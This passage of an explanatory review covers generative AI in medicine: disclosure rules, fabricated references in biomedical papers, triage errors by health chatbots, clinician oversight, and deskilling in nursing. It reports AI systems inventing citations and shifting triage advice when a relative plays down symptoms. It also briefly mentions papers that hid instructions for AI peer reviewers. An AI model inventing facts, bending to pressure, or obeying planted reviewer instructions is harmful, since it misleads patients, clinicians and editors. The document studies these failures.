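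The point about blanket statements is hard to answer, but the point about enforcement applies too widely. Hosseini and colleagues distinguish polishing text from generating it by what the user asked for, which only the user knows. If journals should drop a rule because they cannot catch those who break it, they should also stop requiring disclosure of whole paragraphs written by a model, which Hosseini and colleagues do not propose. Journals already rely on honesty for conflicts of interest. A declaration that no one can verify at submission still gives an editor grounds to act if it later proves false, and ICMJE's clause on misconduct works this way. To guard against bias against second-language writers, editors could make the tick-box compulsory but hide it from reviewers.

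Some publishers are trying to make disclosure easier to do and harder to overlook. Since October 2026, JMIR, which publishes journals on digital health, has asked every author a separate question about generative AI at submission and published the answer. It is too early to know whether more authors will disclose that they used AI.

### AI in peer review

Reviewers can also use chatbots to do their work, which can breach confidentiality. Submitted manuscripts are private, and WAME warns that chatbots retain what users type into them. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* therefore tells reviewers and editors not to upload manuscripts to any AI system that cannot guarantee confidentiality, unless the authors explicitly agree. JAMA's 2026 rules forbid entering manuscripts or reviewers' comments into external AI systems at all.

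Evidence about medical reviewers is scarce. The *BMC Medicine* study cites earlier research on AI conferences, where chatbots may have substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in reviews. Computer scientists probably adopted the tools faster than doctors, so these figures are a poor guide to medicine. Some authors do expect machine reviewers. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* reported on published papers that contained instructions addressed to an AI reviewer.

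### How many references are invented

References are easier to check than prose, because a cited paper either exists or does not, regardless of who wrote the text. Language models are prone to inventing them because titles, authors and page numbers are arbitrary details, like the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues used to explain hallucination. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a test of 13 models from the same year, in which the share of hallucinated references ranged from 14% to 95%. The test measured the models' uncorrected output. Until 2026, no one had measured how many invented references reach print across the biomedical literature.

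After the near miss with the commentary, Topaz set out to count fabricated references. Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*. They examined about 2.5 million papers, dated from January 2023 to February 2026, from PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical articles. They compared each of the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number with the record under that number. Where the two did not match, they used software and an LLM to set aside formatting errors and shortened titles, then searched four databases for the remaining titles. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of the four.

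The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 between 1 January and 18 February 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two, but in one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) noted that the rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. This matters because guideline committees draw on reviews. Topaz has said that the problem directly affects patients, which is plausible but unproven because the audit did not track treatments.

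Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method and got a much larger number than Topaz and colleagues. They measured the share of cited titles that they could not find in any database, took the share before ChatGPT as the normal level of error, and attributed any later excess to hallucination. In a random tenth of PubMed Central's recent papers, the excess reached 0.27% of references by August 2025. At about 51 references per paper, that is roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with the 51 per 10,000 that Topaz and colleagues found at the end of 2025.

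The two estimates differ by more than 25 times. Topaz and colleagues left out every reference without a PubMed number, which an invented paper may well lack, and they measured how many of their detections were correct (91%) but not how many fabrications they missed. Their count is almost certainly too low. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high, because it would include the effect of anything else that made references harder to trace after 2022. The true rate is therefore very uncertain, but the increase is much less so, because both teams found that it happened and that it steepened from mid-2024.

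Topaz and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues explain the date of the rise differently. Topaz and colleagues point to the 100 to 200 days between submission and publication. That delay explains the date only if most authors adopted the tools in late 2023 or afterwards, and Zhao and colleagues cite evidence of rapid uptake early that year. Zhao and colleagues suspect the newer AI search tools and research assistants, which collect references automatically. Neither team proved that LLMs caused the whole rise, although Zhao and colleagues found that preprints in physics, mathematics and computing with more signs of AI writing had more untraceable references. Topaz and colleagues also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. Two authors shared 11 papers in one surgical journal in a single year, with 15 fabricated references on unrelated subjects.

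Hosseini and colleagues say that editors' guidelines quickly ended the practice of naming chatbots as authors, which is believable because any editor can see a byline. The rules had much less effect on problems that are harder to see. Few authors disclose AI use, and invented references multiplied in the years when the rules were spreading. No one has compared similar journals with and without the rules, so these references might have multiplied even faster without them. But ordinary journal checks catch few of them. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints containing untraceable references with their published versions, and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Topaz told Lin that 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted at the time of the audit.

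Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check references automatically before peer review and to review what they have already published. Sabine Kleinert, deputy editor of *The Lancet*, told Lin (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that the journal uses software to screen submissions for references it cannot verify, and rejects papers with inappropriate hallucinated citations even after initially accepting them. She said existing tools still miss the most realistic fakes. In a commentary on the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara called on authors to take responsibility for the entire manuscript, including the references, as WAME had in 2023.

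## Wrong medical answers and the people who rely on them

The main clinical warning of 2023 was that a patient or clinician would believe a fluent but false answer. A doubtful diagnosis or dose is harder to check than a doubtful reference, especially for a patient at home, who may act on it within minutes. At least two failures besides hallucination contribute to this danger and need different remedies, although opinion articles often attributed all of it to hallucination.

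### Hallucination, automation bias and failed communication

If a father asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a toddler and it states a dose that no guideline has ever recommended, that answer is a hallucination. A model that is more accurate, or that looks up the dose before answering, would help.

A nurse who knows the right dose but defers to a wrong one on the screen is showing automation bias. A more accurate model would mislead the nurse less often, but it might also make the nurse less watchful, because people have little reason to keep checking a tool that is nearly always right.

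Communication can fail without anyone saying anything false. A father asking a chatbot about medicine for his child may not mention that the child has already had a cold remedy containing paracetamol, and the chatbot may not ask. The chatbot then answers his question correctly, but the answer is dangerous for the child. Or it may give the right warning in the fourth of six paragraphs, where he misses it.

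Some writers think "hallucination" is the wrong word even for invented facts. In medicine it means perceiving something that is not there, and a language model perceives nothing. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) prefer "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it.

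"Bullshit" suits a bare text predictor, which produces true and false statements by the same process, better than it suits a finished product trained to flag uncertainty. The word also suggests an attitude that a model may not have. *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts* (Bahamonde, 2026) raises a problem closer to clinical work, which is that AI text can blur the distinction in a medical note between what the clinician observed, inferred and verified. If an AI-drafted note records clear lungs when nobody listened to the chest, the statement is unverified, but the lungs may well be clear. "Bullshit" describes that statement better than "hallucination" does, though neither word covers what happened when the father left out the cold remedy.

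### What the journals argued in 2023

In *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine*, Lee, Bubeck and Petro (2023) gave readers of the *New England Journal of Medicine* an early insider report on GPT-4. They worked for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, or for Microsoft's subsidiary Nuance, and the BMJ's conflict-of-interest rules would have barred them from writing an editorial on the subject. They warned that GPT-4's errors could be subtle and stated so convincingly that users would believe them, and they told users to verify the output. They also thought that GPT-4 was good at catching mistakes, including its own, and so might be used to check people's work as well as its own.

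In *Attention is not all you need*, published in *eBioMedicine*, Harrer (2023) thought that without human oversight and responsible design, generative AI would remain a party trick that could spread harmful content on a huge scale. But he expected it to become a trustworthy assistant if developers built it to support human decisions rather than replace them. This placed some of the responsibility on developers, which many shorter articles did not do.

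In *AI-Generated Medical Advice*, published in *JAMA*, the legal scholars Haupt and Marks (2023) wrote that a doctor who consults a chatbot still owes the patient a professional duty of care, but a patient who consults one directly lacks that protection because no professional is involved. This may explain why writers were more critical of LLMs used by laypeople than of those used by professionals, as Haltaufderheide and Ranisch found.

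### The man who ate bromide

The best-known injury in this literature happened to a patient acting alone. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and after he tried to escape, the hospital held him involuntarily. His chloride level looked high because the standard chloride test also registers bromide. A bromide test showed 1,700 mg per litre of blood, while the normal maximum is 7.3 mg.

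As he improved, he explained that he had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him, and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, so he experimented on himself by giving up chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Bromide was once a common ingredient of sedatives and may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century. The man spent three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after he left.

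Two of the four threat-model questions, who was harmed and how, are easy to answer here. The man harmed himself by eating bromide he had bought online with his meals for three months. The cause is less clear. He said he had read that bromide can replace chloride, and Eichenberger and colleagues think ChatGPT's answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. If so, the answer may have been true rather than a hallucination, and the failure was one of communication, because ChatGPT never established that he meant to eat the substitute. Automation bias explains little, since he was following his own plan.

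Eichenberger and colleagues answer the fourth question, who should prevent the harm, by saying that clinicians should consider AI when they ask patients where they get health information. This could have helped the man only if he had seen a clinician during those three months. Developers could have intervened earlier, by training the model to ask what the substitute was for. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 a similar question, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

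The case report establishes that the man had bromide poisoning and makes it plausible that ChatGPT contributed. It cannot show what ChatGPT told him, because the doctors never saw the conversation. They inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0, both long since replaced. A single case also cannot show how often such cases occur, or whether he would have found bromide through an ordinary web search.

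Later accounts were less careful. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states outright that the chatbot suggested the swap, and Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises a *New York Post* headline for sensationalising the report. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (October 2026), Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots. None repeated the mistake, though Illingworth found omissions in their answers to this and other health questions. The test was informal, but it suggests that the products have improved on this question, which was famous by then.

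### What happens when the public asks

Unlike case reports, a randomised study can measure how well people do with a chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

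The models did well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the whole scenario. They did worse when a participant described it.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

About two thirds of the conversations mentioned a relevant condition, but fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included one. People in the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than these participants. The groups did about equally well at deciding what to do, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

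To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out important information, and more symptoms came up later in only 7 of those. The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model's advice to one was to seek emergency care, and its advice to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

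Participants also struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their selection was only slightly more accurate than the full list. They often failed to take up correct answers, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias, whereas the 2023 articles had mainly warned that people would believe wrong ones.

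The study also casts doubt on the usual tests of medical chatbots. A model's scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using it. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, the LLMs named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

All three models date from 2024 and have been superseded. Newer models may get more information from their users, but that needs testing with real users, because the older models could already produce most of the answers. The participants were also acting out a written scenario. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it worse. Chatbots still had trouble with incomplete information in a Mass General Brigham study published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026. According to TechTarget, they gave the right final diagnosis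 more than 90% of the time when they had comprehensive information, but failed more than 80% of the time to produce an adequate differential diagnosis, the list of possibilities a doctor draws up early on.

### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within seven weeks, *Nature Medicine* had published a test of it, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions, and the researchers ran each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. For each of the 960 prompts, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

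The model rated 33 of 64 emergency prompts (52%) as less urgent than the doctors did, and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also advised 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none to an emergency department. In some asthma cases, its explanation mentioned a sign that breathing was failing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Its crisis messages for suicidal users were also inconsistent.

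The 52% figure spread quickly. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a post on a family medicine journal's blog, repeated it. But the 64 prompts behind the figure were variants of only four case descriptions, all of either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health did not underrate the emergency in any of 128 prompts. The result is good evidence of a weakness in emergencies that build up gradually, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

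The test's format, which required a single letter from A to D and didn't allow clarifying questions, may also have affected the result. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues compared answer formats using their own asthma case in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count rose from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

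They then ran the original 60 case descriptions, without the variations, through six models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergencies, the models underrated the urgency in 17% of answers with the original format. Free answers did worse this time, with 50% counted as underrating it. But all of those free answers advised the patient to get care the same day. The four-point scale had no same-day option, so this advice had to count as either "within 24–48 hours" or "emergency department now". Many free answers also told the patient to check something first and go to hospital if it was bad.

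Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that a triage error rate depends heavily on how the tester asks the question and scores the reply. They did not refute the original result, because they could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. Ramaswamy and colleagues could respond that a patient struggling to breathe may not read a long conditional reply to the end. The behavior of participants in Bean and colleagues' study suggests that this objection has merit.

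*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested slightly newer models on respiratory questions and found fewer errors. ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency in 4.7% of 150 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. Among the high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. Even 8% of high-risk cases is a lot for a product with millions of users, though the questions came from researchers and not from patients.

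### The harm of doing without

Warnings about wrong answers leave out the patients whom a chatbot might have helped. Doctors don't write case reports about diagnoses that everyone missed and a model would have caught. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch asked writers to compare LLMs with the care that patients would otherwise get, which is sometimes poor or absent. If a tool prevents more harm than it causes, a hospital that bans it also harms patients, although nobody will trace that harm to the ban.

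The argument is strongest where doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the mostly rich OECD countries. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed one, Njeri, who credited an AI tool with helping her catch a child's heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

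The tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. It runs GPT-4o in the background while the clinical officer fills in the patient's electronic record. After each important entry, such as a diagnosis or prescription, the model compares the record with Kenyan guidelines and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow signal but must open and acknowledge a red one before they continue. They always make the final decision.

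Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result.

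*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial, led from outside both companies. The team assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

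After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions partly because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, one of which had 585 control patients and 90 in the AI group. The trial therefore did not show that the tool made patients healthier. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely.

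Expert reviewers who read the notes were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI Consult. This is weaker evidence of better care than it may seem, because the tool prompts clinicians about what they have written, and the reviewers judged the same written record. The reviewers found no serious adverse event that the tool had caused, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms, or rare benefits such as in the case of the child with the heart defect. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial of deaths and hospital admissions would need more than 100,000 patients.

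The Kenyan evidence therefore gives some support to the argument that not using language models harms patients, but less than reports of fewer errors suggested. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, so a clinic with lower standards might benefit more. A newer model might also do better than GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. The model cost about four US cents per patient, less than the clinics' patients saved on antibiotics, so even a small benefit is attractive.

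### Whether a human check is enough

Most articles in 2023 proposed that clinicians check the model's output as a safeguard. This became official policy in April 2024, when the US Federation of State Medical Boards declared the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, quotes the policy and asks whether doctors can do the checking expected of them.

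Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in 5% of cases, and a doctor who checks its answers catches four out of five of these. Only 1% of patients are exposed to a dangerous answer. But this assumes that seeing the wrong answer doesn't make the doctor worse at spotting it. If it does, and the doctor catches only two out of five, the figure is 3%.

*Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026), published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* late that year, argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add to each other rather than cancel out. The paper does not measure this effect, but there is evidence for both parts of the argument.

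*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes the best evidence on how clinicians handle wrong answers, an experiment in Lahore by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. The researchers recruited 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. In one of these, a woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle disease. The planted advice suggested ALS, which is fatal, and cited a test result the physicians had never received.

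Physicians offered the flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those offered accurate advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot. The experiment shows that trained physicians can be misled, but the size of the gap is a poor guide to ordinary practice, where far fewer than half of the answers should contain serious errors. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may also come from accurate advice raising the other group's scores.

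Models pick up errors from the people who use them. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added a relative or friend who played down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health changed its advice more often in borderline cases, though mostly within limits that doctors considered acceptable. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports on research in *NEJM AI* in which models showed the same biases as doctors, often more strongly. A doctor and a model that share a bias are likely to be wrong about the same patients, so checking one against the other is likely to miss those errors.

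Human checkers can also reject good advice. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and not at all in 23%. The experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Clinicians who defer too much or too little need to know when the tool is likely to be right, and they can't learn that from a general instruction to be careful.

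Some writers conclude that the human is less reliable than the model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not improve the diagnoses of 50 physicians, although NEJM Clinician (2024) noted that GPT-4 did better on its own. Medical Economics describes a later comparison in which OpenAI's o3, since superseded, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, compared with 16% for twenty internists on a subset of those cases.

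These results give reason to doubt that a doctor's review always improves an answer, but they are weak grounds for removing the doctor. In such comparisons, someone has already examined the patient and written up the findings, which is much of what a doctor contributes. In Bean and colleagues' study, models that did very well on complete written cases did much worse when an untrained person had to supply the information.

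Clinicians now rely on such tools so heavily that checking each answer is difficult. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) summarises a *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions. Between January 2024 and June 2026, 952,008 US clinicians sent it about 271 million questions. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of the questions fell outside the clinician's own field. Looking up unfamiliar subjects is a sensible use of a reference tool, but clinicians are least able to notice mistakes on those subjects. The study measured use, not whether the answers were right, and three of the study's authors worked for OpenEvidence. Checking may become harder if clinicians lose skills that they no longer practise.

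One possible improvement is to have clinicians form a judgement before they see the model's. At Penda the clinician records a diagnosis and the model then comments on it, whereas physicians in the Lahore experiment could consult the model while they were still working out the case. The two settings differ in too many other ways to show which order is better, and the Penda clinicians' handling of red alerts shows that the order alone does not solve the problem. A 2026 editorial in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, summarised in *Human-AI dyads need new evaluation models*, recommends evaluating the clinician and the AI as a pair. This would at least measure whether the check works, which most tests of models alone cannot do.

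Patients who ask a chatbot at home have no clinician to check its answers, so the remedy that the journals proposed most often is missing from the use that worried them most. Bean and colleagues want developers to test their systems with real users before releasing them, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before it goes on sale, as medical devices do. Both proposals would make the company that supplies the answers, rather than the person reading them, responsible for preventing harm.

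## Loss of clinical skill and of human care

Clinicians who check a model's answer have to know enough to see when it is wrong. Writers in health journals worried that this knowledge would fade through deskilling, the loss of a professional skill because a machine does the work that kept it in practice. Trainees who rely on a model from the start of their course may never acquire the skill in the first place. Writers in nursing journals also worried that chatbots would displace the watching, talking and comforting that nurses regard as part of care, a concern that got much less space elsewhere.

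### What nursing journals published

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Using ChatGPT in Nursing*, searched four databases for publications on ChatGPT and nursing up to 3 September 2023. They kept 30 of 320 records, all from 2023. Twelve were editorials, six were letters and only three were original research articles, two of which tested ChatGPT on national nursing examinations. Twenty of the 30 dealt with education and ten with practice, with some overlap.

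For each concern, the review cites the items that raised it.

| Concern | Items cited |
|---|---|
| Impersonal communication that lacks empathy | 6 |
| Weaker critical thinking and related study skills | 6 |
| Incorrect or biased information | 5 |
| Leaks of patients' private information | 5 |
| Plagiarism and academic dishonesty | 4 |
| Damage to assessment based on essays | 2 |

These citations are examples and may be incomplete, and the numbers are very small. Still, nurses seem to have written roughly as often about empathy as about wrong answers.

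### Cheating and learning

O'Connor's editorial of December 2022, which briefly listed ChatGPT as its second author, was among the first to raise the problem for education. As Zhou, Li and colleagues summarise it, ChatGPT could play a patient for students to practise on and help them with their writing, but it could also encourage plagiarism and undermine assessment that relies on essays. The assessment problem is broader than plagiarism because a nursing school sets essays partly to find out whether students can reason about a patient. Once a chatbot can write a passable essay, the school learns less from every essay, including those that students write themselves.

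O'Connor, Permana and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Artificial intelligence in nursing education 2*, published in *Nursing Times*, that students should learn to use AI appropriately and know the threats it poses to academic integrity, professional practice and patients. Archibald and Clark (2023), in *ChatGTP* [sic], outlined three ways nursing and health science might respond to ChatGPT. They saw uses for it in tutoring, course materials and assessment, and argued that educators should deal with its influence rather than avoid it.

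*Chatting or cheating?*, by Choi, Lee and colleagues in Hong Kong (2023), gives the fullest version of the educational argument. It argues that students who ask ChatGPT instead of consulting textbooks and journal articles may not learn to find, judge and combine evidence for themselves. They would then lack these skills as nurses, who make complex decisions about patients every day. Students might also withdraw from teachers and classmates, and so miss practice in dealing with people, which they will need with patients and colleagues.

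Cheating and failure to learn are separate problems, although the editorials often discuss them together. A student who already reasons well can cheat to save time, while another can use ChatGPT with the teacher's permission, declare it, and learn nothing. Detection software and lessons on honesty address only the cheating.

Choi and colleagues have proposals for the second student. They think a ban is unrealistic, and suggest setting work in which students check a care plan from ChatGPT against research and clinical guidelines, reflect in writing on their own experience, or defend their ideas aloud. Some of these suggestions have dated badly, because a chatbot can invent a reflective essay about a difficult shift as easily as it can summarise a textbook, and a student can read out a script it wrote. Checking a flawed plan is a better exercise, but students must already know enough to find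 the flaws, and a first-year student may not. Discussion and simulation, which Choi and colleagues also recommend, are harder to delegate to a chatbot because someone else in the room can ask a follow-up question.

By 2024 the tone of some articles had become more alarmed. Sharifi Kelarijani, Safdari and Golitaleb (2024), in *Every coin has two sides*, fear that students will trust ChatGPT too much, talk less with experienced nurses, and graduate without clinical reasoning or the ability to communicate with patients. They want the tools regulated before their use becomes "as uncontrollable as the COVID-19 pandemic". Their point about experienced nurses is good, since much of what a ward nurse knows is not in textbooks. But they present no evidence that students who use ChatGPT talk to their teachers less, and the comparison with a pandemic makes their warning more dramatic without supporting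 it.

### Nursing and medicine compared

The editorials on practice were more favourable than this suggests. Scerri and Morin (2023), in *Using chatbots like ChatGPT to support nursing practice*, introduced the tool to readers of the *Journal of Clinical Nursing* as a way to help draft educational, clinical and scientific documents, though they incorrectly called it open source. According to Zhou, Li and colleagues, this editorial and another by Odom-Forren (2023) both listed nurses' quick access to information about illnesses and medicines as a benefit. Both also warned of incorrect answers and of cold, impersonal communication that might damage nurses' relationships with patients. Scerri and Morin added the risk to patients' privacy.

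Physicians' journals mentioned the same dangers with a different emphasis. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024), a review in the *Singapore Medical Journal*, has a short section headed "Obsolescence, Dehumanization and Deskilling". It covers fears that AI will take doctors' jobs, and that students will use ChatGPT to write their essays and doctors will use it to write their reports. The review argues that medicine will need human doctors as long as someone must be held accountable. Despite the word "Dehumanization" in its heading, the section does not discuss how patients experience dealing with a machine.

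One review cannot represent all of medicine, but the early counts from across medicine also found little about the relationship between doctor and patient. How nursing defines itself may be part of the explanation. Sharifi Kelarijani and colleagues describe nursing as both an art and a science, in which nurses adapt their knowledge to the individual patient and convey feeling. In *ChatGPT answers a frequently asked question about nursing*, published in *Nursing Inquiry*, Danielis and Zanotti (2023) asked the chatbot what nursing is and what it is not. Nurses have insisted for decades that they do more than carry out doctors' orders, so they had reason to notice a machine that could produce their paperwork.

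The two professions also expected harm to happen in different ways. In the typical medical warning of 2023, a false answer harms a patient soon after someone believes it. In the nursing education articles, a habit formed at college harms a patient some years later, and nurse educators are responsible for preventing it. The nursing warning is much harder to confirm or refute, because no case report will link a nurse's failure to notice a deteriorating patient to an essay that a language model wrote for that nurse at college.

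### A care plan for Emily

Mental health nurses at the University of Southampton tested ChatGPT on care planning, an important part of their work. In *Could artificial intelligence write mental health nursing care plans?*, Woodnutt, Allen and colleagues (2023) invented a patient called Emily and told ChatGPT in one sentence that she harmed herself and struggled to engage with dialectical behaviour therapy, a talking therapy that teaches people to manage overwhelming emotions. They then compared ChatGPT's plan with national guidance and their own experience.

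ChatGPT's plan for Emily looked competent. Its three goals matched central aims of dialectical behavior therapy (DBT), and it included a safety plan and regular reviews. But it described Emily as a socially isolated, unemployed 25-year-old with borderline personality disorder and a history of substance abuse, none of which was in the prompt. Woodnutt and colleagues suspect that the substance abuse came from stereotypes in the training text. The plan left out Emily's family and confused whole modules of DBT with single skills. It also referred to her "ambivalence" and "lack of progress", although DBT clinicians try to assume that the patient is doing her best. A layperson or an inexperienced nurse might have missed all of these problems.

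Woodnutt and colleagues object mainly to the loss of contact between nurse and patient, rather than to these mistakes. They argue that planning care with someone who self-harms is a negotiation, in which the nurse can show empathy and hope and the patient can find that someone takes her seriously. Under national guidance, nurses should already avoid rating scales for many parts of a self-harm assessment, because a form can reassure the professional while putting a barrier between them and the patient. Woodnutt and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to ChatGPT, and conclude that it has no place at present in assessing patients or planning their care. When they asked ChatGPT about the risks of using it with people who self-harm, its list included lack of empathy and over-reliance by staff, so the standard objections were already common enough for a language model to reproduce them.

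The mistakes are evidence only about ChatGPT as it was in March 2023, working from a single sentence, as Woodnutt and colleagues partly admit. A current model given Emily's full notes would be less likely to invent a history for her. The argument about negotiation would apply even to a flawless plan, because Emily would still have had no part in making it. But a nurse could meet that objection by spending an hour with Emily, agreeing the goals with her, and then having a model write them up. Woodnutt and colleagues seem to accept something like this when they say that ChatGPT could relieve nurses of basic administrative work and leave them more time for the relationship with the patient.

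### Whether reliance costs people their skill

The warning about deskilling can be set out as an argument:

1. Clinicians and students who use an LLM for a task do less of the thinking themselves.
2. People who stop doing that thinking get worse at it, and people who never start do not become good at it.
3. Patients still need clinicians who can do it unaided.
4. Therefore reliance on LLMs will harm patients.

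The first premise is true of some uses and false of others. In *Nurses' Attitudes and Experiences With Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a neonatal nurse described checking a baby's colour, muscle tone and response whenever the AI suggested breathing trouble, and said, "The AI points me in a direction, but I still make the call." Another nurse said that the tool sometimes challenged a suspicion and so prevented complacency. These nurses may be thinking as hard as before, or harder, unlike a student who pastes in an assignment and hands in the reply.

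The evidence writers cite most often for the second premise comes from colonoscopy and does not involve LLMs. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced image-recognition software to help find polyps, which are growths in the bowel, to see how they performed with the software off. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer.

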